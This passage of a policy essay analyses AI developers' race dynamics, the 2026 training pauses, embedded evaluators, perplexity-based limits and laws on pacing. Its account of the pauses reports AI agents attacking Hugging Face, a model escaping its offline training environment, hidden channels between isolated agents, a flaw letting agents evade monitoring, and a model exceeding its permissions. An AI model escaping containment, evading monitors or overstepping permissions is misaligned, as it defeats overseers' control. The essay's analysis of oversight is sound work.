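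The speed of safety progress is not fixed either. If developers that slowed down moved people and chips to safety research, g might rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The two cutoffs would then fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.06 and 0.15, and always racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.2. But if safety researchers need stronger models to learn from, a slowdown could reduce g. If g fell to 0.2, the cutoffs would rise to 0.16 and 0.4, and developers would be less willing to pace.

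Nobody can measure the safety threshold. Two developers may both intend to stay below it but disagree about where it is, so each thinks the other is racing. If both have promised to race forever after any violation, such a mistake could end their cooperation. A workable agreement would need limits that both sides can check and some way to forgive errors.

The firms in both models also care only about the profits they would lose. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the harm to society. If they don't, they may race at risks that almost nobody else would accept. At a hazard of 0.09 a year, just under the lower cutoff, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 59%, and both firms still earn more by racing. A 20% chance over ten years, or a hazard of about 0.022 a year, is far too low to make them slow down.

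The numbers are invented, but the cutoff rises with the profit growth that faster development brings. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in 2024 and tenfold again in 2025. Revenue is not profit and growth like that can't last, but while it does, a company that cares only about money has a strong reason to keep going. But company leaders also have their own lives and families to think about, and some clearly care about the rest of humanity, so they may be willing to slow down well before a profit model would predict.

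### When one developer thinks the danger is small

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard, whereas real developers disagree about it. Suppose A believes the hazard is 0.2 a year and B believes it is 0.05, with the other numbers as before. B expects racing to be worth 6.67 and pacing 5, so it races. A would have preferred joint pacing, but with B racing, A expects 3.33 from racing and 1.82 from pacing, so it races too, although it believes there is a 63% chance of a catastrophe within five years.

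B is acting sensibly on its own estimate, though to A it looks just like the irrational rival that never stops. Neither firm has misunderstood the other or broken a promise, and better monitoring would not help. As in the unilateralist's curse, a company that doubts the danger can prevent a slowdown even if all its rivals want one and all of them are honest.

It may also be hard to tell whether a developer's optimism is sincere or just convenient. A developer has a reason to call the danger small if it would gain by racing, or large if it is behind. Shared evidence would make both claims easier to test. In July, Hassabis proposed that American developers share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch, according to Semafor. If major risks emerged, the leading developers could then coordinate a slowdown.

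In the example, evidence that raised B's estimate above 0.1 would make joint pacing possible. Evidence that lowered A's estimate below 0.1 would also end the disagreement, but then both firms would be content to race.

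## What developers have done when caution was costly

The formal models assume that companies care only about profit. We can partly check this assumption by looking at what the companies did when they had something to lose by being cautious, as long as we separate their promises from their conduct. They made their boldest promises in years when they had far less to lose by keeping them.

### Promises to stop

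In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

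Under the clause, the follower must give way, but the leader doesn't have to slow down. If every developer kept such a promise, the leader could take its time. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve help, and a company that has spent billions trying to win has a strong incentive to decide that its rival doesn't qualify.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from early 2023, still cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as protections against bad incentives. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 it published new principles that contain no offer to step aside, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter remained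 on its website, so the clause may formally still apply, but in November OpenAI was competing with Anthropic model by model.

The best-known request for a pause came from outside the companies, in a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it called on governments to impose one if the developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

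No leading developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, so the company could have agreed without giving up much right away, but it didn't. Musk signed the letter and launched xAI four months later. The letter helped bring the subject into politics, and that November governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety. But the letter gave no company a reason to stop before the others did.

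The commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, did not depend on what other developers did. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, with stricter security and safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. If Anthropic's models reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or delay deployment until they were.

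In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic said it made the change because, if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

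That turns the third premise into company policy. The argument is strong if rivals are much more dangerous than the company making it, but weaker if all developers are about equally dangerous. A company that considers itself unusually careful will naturally believe that its rivals are the main danger.

### Clauses about careless rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already given themselves room to respond to less careful rivals. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more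 protective than the rival's.

Google DeepMind's clause, in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, is broader and vaguer than OpenAI's. Google recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and warns that its own use of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google can invoke the clause without a particular release by a rival, and the clause includes no promise like OpenAI's to announce an adjustment.

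Anthropic had a similar exception in its 2024 policy. If a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because the extra risk it added would be small.

That reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose one of the four careful developers in the earlier example relaxes its safeguards, and its risk doubles from 2% to 4%. The total risk rises from 35.4% to 36.8%, an increase that may look negligible beside the careless company's 30%. If all four do it, the total is 40.5%. Each relaxation may also give the next company grounds to relax. OpenAI limits this by requiring itself to stay more protective than the offending rival, and its promise to announce any change would at least let outsiders see it happening.

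### The pauses of 2026

Even with these weaker promises, developers stopped some of their work in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let workloads resume one at a time. On 7 August, it determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which a model could create entirely new ways to cause severe harm.

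On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* described this as "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI held the large run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September.

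Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any development over safety. That depends on whether we count suspending access to a model. In a July post, OpenAI said it had done this with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, after the model behaved in unwanted ways. Staff wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

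The second training pause began on 20 September. By then OpenAI was training its frontier models in an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web, and one of them found a way out through a mistake in the network settings. OpenAI stopped frontier training and had teams of its own agents attack the research environment. According to a company post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to break out of virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program), and hidden channels through which isolated agents could communicate.

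OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and restarted on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its statement that it had "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" (running the models inside the company). The models now train without live internet access. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify changing it, but it has not described those safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

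The September pause ended after 11 days, when OpenAI was satisfied with its own repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a separate review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

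OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A rival that had paused in response could have stayed paused for those three weeks without knowing that OpenAI was training again. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, delays like this make firms reluctant to rely on each other.

OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, confirmed that the company had held the model back. OpenAI did release the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

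Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The table also includes Anthropic's postponement of pre-training in November.

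| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Trigger | What rivals did | What it released afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment; largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks | Anthropic made separate cuts after its own incidents | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
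| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Unauthorised access during tests; faults in training | OpenAI paused for its own reasons | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September |
| Meta, by September | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | No known match | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use | 11 days | A model got out of its offline environment | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
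| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model exceeded its permissions in tests | Anthropic and Google released stronger models than GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Concern about the pace; no single incident | OpenAI proposed limits on capability the same day | Nothing yet from the delayed run |

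Anthropic had also withdrawn earlier Fable and Mythos models, but Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the withdrawal to government directives, so it was not voluntary restraint.

No rival is known to have paused because another developer did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pauses across companies and countries. Competition law may be part of the difficulty. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists an agreement to pause when models breach safety thresholds among the ways developers could cooperate. He warns that fear of antitrust action may deter even useful cooperation, since authorities could treat a joint pause as competitors agreeing to restrict output. But a company can still decide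 on its own to match a rival's pause.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of the burden is ongoing: OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With the same supply of chips, it can therefore run about a sixth less of that work than a rival that monitors nothing.

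OpenAI also lost ground for a time. Anthropic announced its new model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed Astra on an overall index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News (*OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), which it released on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

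Less than seven weeks after restarting training, OpenAI had cut Anthropic's lead on the Artificial Analysis index from about eight points to three and moved back ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62, up from about 57 for the older Astra, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Carbon 60. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI may have been further ahead without the pauses, but its rivals might have overtaken it anyway.

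Under Gan's model, such short pauses should do little lasting damage. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September totaled 25 days. If one of three equal developers lost that much time, its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33% to about 32%. A six-week delay would lower it to 31%, and a one-year delay to 17%. OpenAI probably lost less than the 25-day figure implies, because it continued other training in August. These pauses therefore don't show whether a developer would accept the kind of loss described in the third premise.

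Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points to stay true to its mission. The clearest example is from 2022, when Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not offer Claude to the public until the following March. OpenAI gained a huge lead among ordinary users that lasted for years. But nobody in the spring of 2022 knew how popular a chatbot would become, so Anthropic did not knowingly give up a market of that size. It also kept developing new models, and by November 2026 it had the highest-scoring one.

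Anthropic still gives up some sales. It offers Fable 5.2 to everyone but limits Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, to authorised organisations. Those restrictions reduce misuse without slowing the company's research.

None of these cases shows a frontier developer knowingly accepting a lasting loss of position, and OpenAI's later releases don't suggest that it has become reluctant to build more dangerous systems. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters before releasing it, so the company was cautious in the first sense, doing safety work on each model, while still moving quickly.

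### Restraint, repair or publicity

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed several explanations for the August pauses. Cynics thought the leading companies wanted to shut out competitors, cut spending before going public, or hide a shortage of computing power. The other possibility was that the companies feared losing control of what they were building.

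A shortage of computing power poorly explains OpenAI's behaviour. The company reserved substantial computing power for attacking its own systems and spent more on monitoring, which a company short of chips would try to avoid. A shortage could still have made pausing cheaper, since chips that are not training a model can serve customers. Saving money for a few weeks would also do little to improve the accounts of a company planning to go public.

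Security repair explains more of what OpenAI did, but not all of it. Both of its training pauses followed containment failures, and in September it resumed once it had closed the gaps it found. Any company whose test system had just broken into another firm might do the same, whatever it thought about the speed of AI progress. But in August OpenAI held back its largest training run to gather evidence that its models were aligned, as well as to secure the computers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach. On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning continues.

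OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of real restraint. The company had a finished product and a planned release date, and its rivals were gaining on it. Fixing the network would not have been enough, because the fault was in the model's behavior. The decision met the second part of caution, readiness to withhold a model. OpenAI had less reason to accept the third part, a slower pace, and it was selling a stronger model by mid-November.

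Publicity probably affected how the companies described their pauses more than whether they paused. "Pacing" sounds better than an admission that agents had escaped again, and OpenAI announced its stops much more promptly than its October restart. But a company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to tell investors that its models attack other firms. The timing of Anthropic's announcement is also evidence against a publicity motive. Its shares went on sale on 19 November, and it announced 11 days later that it was postponing pre-training. By then it no longer needed to attract buyers for the offering, though it still had a share price and a reputation to protect.

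That postponement is a better test of restraint than the earlier pauses, because Anthropic had no new breach to repair. But it was also in a good position to wait. It led the Artificial Analysis index, and under its revised policy it still expects to consider pausing when it has a lead. If a rival overtakes it before January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend the delay while behind, a situation in which it no longer promises to pause.

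## Audits, speed limits and laws that would bind every developer

Anthropic can end its delay at any time, and its rivals don't have to join it. An industry-wide rule would need a defined restriction, someone to check compliance, and a penalty for companies that break it. Most proposals made in 2026 define the restriction fairly clearly but leave the penalty vague.

### From a request for tools to a proposed law

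In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter itself places no restrictions on developers and does not specify a limit, an inspector or a penalty.

That modesty probably helped the letter attract support. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the 1,224 signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. By an informal count soon after publication, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. xAI was absent, although Musk backed Amodei's call for slower progress in September.

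Amodei had already asked for more in a June essay. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wrote that the policies safety advocates had mostly pursued until then, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were not enough.

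Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and called them the key to verifying any promise about pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards while legislators work on laws, because laws take time. A company that broke a voluntary standard would risk bad publicity and perhaps the end of its rivals' cooperation.

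The November essay proposes a law built on five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) summarises:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any it considered unsafe.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
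- A powerful new model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Amodei notes that Anthropic had long supported risk assessments for commercially available models. Extending them to training and internal use would cover tests like the one during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

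Mowshowitz supports the assessments and Amodei's call for independent audits of them, but he doubts that a law could stop a company from submitting an empty report. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one of its own. Keeping two frameworks is not necessarily deceptive, because a company will promise less in a document that a court can enforce. A legal duty may therefore make companies' promises more dependable but less candid.

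Amodei wants the federal law to set minimum requirements and let states go further in most areas. A company that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, but he thinks such lawsuits are not enough by themselves.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as "AI too powerful for humans to control". A ban would avoid arguments over the right speed, but it would raise the same measurement problem as pacing, because the law would have to define that level of power before anyone reached it.

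### A waiting period for self-improvement

The speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the most specific of the five principles. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a model with significantly higher capabilities may improve future frontier models. According to *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, Ekonomist's Turkish account of the essay, a competent agency could extend the wait considerably. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, Amodei argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately working on the next generation.

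A hypothetical example shows how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose building a new model takes 60 days with today's best model, and each new model doubles the speed of research once researchers are allowed to use it. While they wait, they keep using the older models.

| Waiting period | Fourth new model finished | Time since the third |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 112.5 | 7.5 days |
| 14 days | Day 133.5 | 14.5 days |
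| 60 days | Day 180 | 30 days |
| 90 days | Day 195 | 30 days |

A 14-day wait delays the fourth model by three weeks, and a 60-day wait delays it by almost ten weeks. But the gap between models still shrinks in every row, because a fixed wait postpones each speed-up without cancelling it. If research accelerated like this, the agency would have to keep extending the wait, so its power to extend it matters more than the initial length.

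A developer could also try to avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Ten models that are each 5% better than the last add up to a 63% improvement, though no single step looks significant. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, rather than with the model just before it. Someone would also have to check which models the company's researchers were using, and an embedded evaluator could do that better than an official who sees only published products.

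The wait lowers risk only if people use it well. Anthropic says its separate delay in pre-training let it move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests there was useful work to do.

### What embedded evaluators have been allowed to see

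Anthropic and OpenAI promised "employee-like access" in September. In the negotiations that followed, both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic announced its terms with METR in mid-October. OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

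Apollo has published the most detail about its arrangement with OpenAI. The table compares that arrangement with METR's at Anthropic, using CNA's report, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
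| Systems | About the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

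Anthropic's terms come much closer to the original promise, at least for METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

Of OpenAI's four assessors, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which sounds closer to consulting than to auditing. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

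Contact with staff is the weakest part of OpenAI's arrangement. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

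These limits matter because OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who could read internal messages or talk to staff in private would have been more likely to hear about them. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who had a similar warning but was not on the list could not talk to the evaluator without OpenAI knowing.

OpenAI replied that no industry standard for embedded evaluation exists yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the attack. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak may hold a grudge, but the published terms support his view that the access falls short of the promise.

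Companies also choose their own evaluators, who may hesitate to be too harsh for fear of losing access. Under the terms published so far, an evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the public but has no stated power to stop a training run.

### Why audits of safety need not limit speed

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord. thezvi observes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of "employee-like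 access" when it announced the assessors.

The accord covers more of the industry than any promise by Anthropic and OpenAI alone. But an auditor who checks whether a company's controls work as described can rate the company well however fast it is developing AI. CNA reports that AI companies promote outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely "without slowing its development". Anthropic didn't have to do anything in response to METR's finding that it was progressing twice as fast as before. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to do more safety work lowers the risk much less than limiting every developer's speed.

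An audit does limit speed if the developer has to pass it before continuing, as in the AI Futures Project's safety-case regime. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. An AI developer would have to make its case before taking the next step, and wait if the case failed. Because the developer has to prove safety, a new danger that nobody understands is a reason to stop.

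Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI that show what part of a safety case might look like: that training did not encourage a model to subvert its developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke it to do so, that it has not tried to during internal use, and that its reasoning would reveal any attempt. Each claim is specific enough for evidence to count against it. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but under the AI Futures Project's regime a failure would also halt the work.

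The reliability of a safety case depends heavily on who judges it. A company that reviews its own case can approve it, much as OpenAI decided for itself when to end its September pause. An outside reviewer who lacks the company's knowledge may accept a bad argument or reject a good one. The AI Futures Project itself expects a large risk to remain even under a strict regime.

### What a limit could measure

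A limit on pace needs a quantity that people can check, and each candidate would give developers a different way to cheat.

| What the rule limits | Advantage | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Inspectors can count chips and check electricity use | Better algorithms; more work after the main training run |
| Share of computing power spent on research | Restrains the race directly | Calling research "safety work" or "customer service"; buying more chips |
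| Automation of research | Targets recursive self-improvement | People who approve the AI's work without examining it |
| Scores on tests of ability | Closest to the actual danger | Weak tests; models that hide what they can do |
| Pretraining perplexity | Developers can track it during training | Improvements made after pre-training |

If better algorithms each year halve the computing power needed for a given result, as in the earlier invented example, a fixed cap on computing power permits four times as much effective training after two years. A cap on the share of computing power spent on research fails in a similar way. A developer whose total computing power doubles every six months could cut that share from 50% to 25%, and six months later it would be using as much for research as before.

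OpenAI made its own suggestion on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes tracking how well a model predicts text after pre-training. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

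and its perplexity is exp(L). Lower values mean better predictions. The table converts published values of L into the typical probability, exp(−L), that a model gives to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms. Microsoft supplied its own figure in support of the proposal, as reported by thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
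|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that important new abilities have appeared along with these seemingly small changes, including some that nobody predicted. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

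International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The proposal also sets no penalty. For now it is a way to measure progress towards a limit that developers have not yet agreed on.

Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. An employee of METR, speaking for himself, preferred it for this reason, since more efficient use of computing power seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. A developer can also track perplexity during pre-training and stop before exceeding the limit, whereas many tests of ability need a finished model.

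Its greatest weakness is that it does not account for later training. Pachocki concedes that teaching models to reason in writing made them much more capable without lowering their perplexity. According to thezvi, the perplexity of OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

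Comparing companies is also hard. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If both have a total prediction error of 800, the first has a log-perplexity, or error per token, of 0.8 and the second 1.0. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead, which would fix this. But the companies would also need a common text, and OpenAI's current figures come from tests on its internal code. Microsoft's model can be compared with OpenAI's only because it splits text the same way and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

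A limit would also change how developers might cheat. They normally want their models to score well, so the worry is that they will train on the test. A developer near the limit would instead want its model to predict badly. It could argue for a test text unlike its training data, or stop pre-training just short of the limit and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning. Evaluators would need access to the model and the right to choose the text themselves.

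Another difficulty Pachocki mentions is that perplexity has an unknown lower limit, because no model can predict real text perfectly. Near that limit, a tiny fall in perplexity could mean a large gain in intelligence, so equal reductions would become more dangerous as models improved.

Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless called perplexity a natural measure to track in many pacing schemes. It would work best alongside tests of ability and a record of the computing power used after pre-training, because each covers some of what perplexity misses. Anthropic prefers tests of ability but has not named a concrete alternative, according to thezvi. The company may also struggle to publish its own figures before 14 December, when the legal quiet period after its flotation ends.

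### Laws that can stop a release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, so both are closer to the transparency laws that Amodei considers insufficient than to his November proposal.

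States can also sue developers, as California did with OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful, but courts usually act after the harm and may take years. A developer that improves its models every few months could finish many new ones before the first judgment.

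The European Union has stronger powers under its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it. That can stop sales to some 450 million people, but it is much less effective against a model that an American company uses only in its own research, where recursive self-improvement would begin.

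### Would an agreement break competition law?

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint slowdown could well count as one. Good intentions are a weak defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Private plaintiffs can also sue for three times their losses, and consumers filed an antitrust suit in September 2026. Amodei acknowledged that month that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

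There are several legal routes to a slowdown besides each company choosing one on its own. Competitors may lobby together for a law, because the courts protect lobbying even when the law would reduce competition. Congress could set a limit, or exempt an agreement from antitrust law if a public body supervises it. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Justice Department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an arrangement, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

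The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Companies that share information about a dangerous fault or adopt the same safety test can still compete on speed. An agreement not to train beyond a certain perplexity restricts the product itself, so it has a greater need for government approval. The measures that would do most to slow the race are therefore the hardest for companies to adopt on their own, and the current administration opposes a slowdown.

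### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

A limit could also help the companies that are already ahead, as Dorsey fears. Suppose audits and security rules cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. The small company may have to close or sell itself to a larger one.

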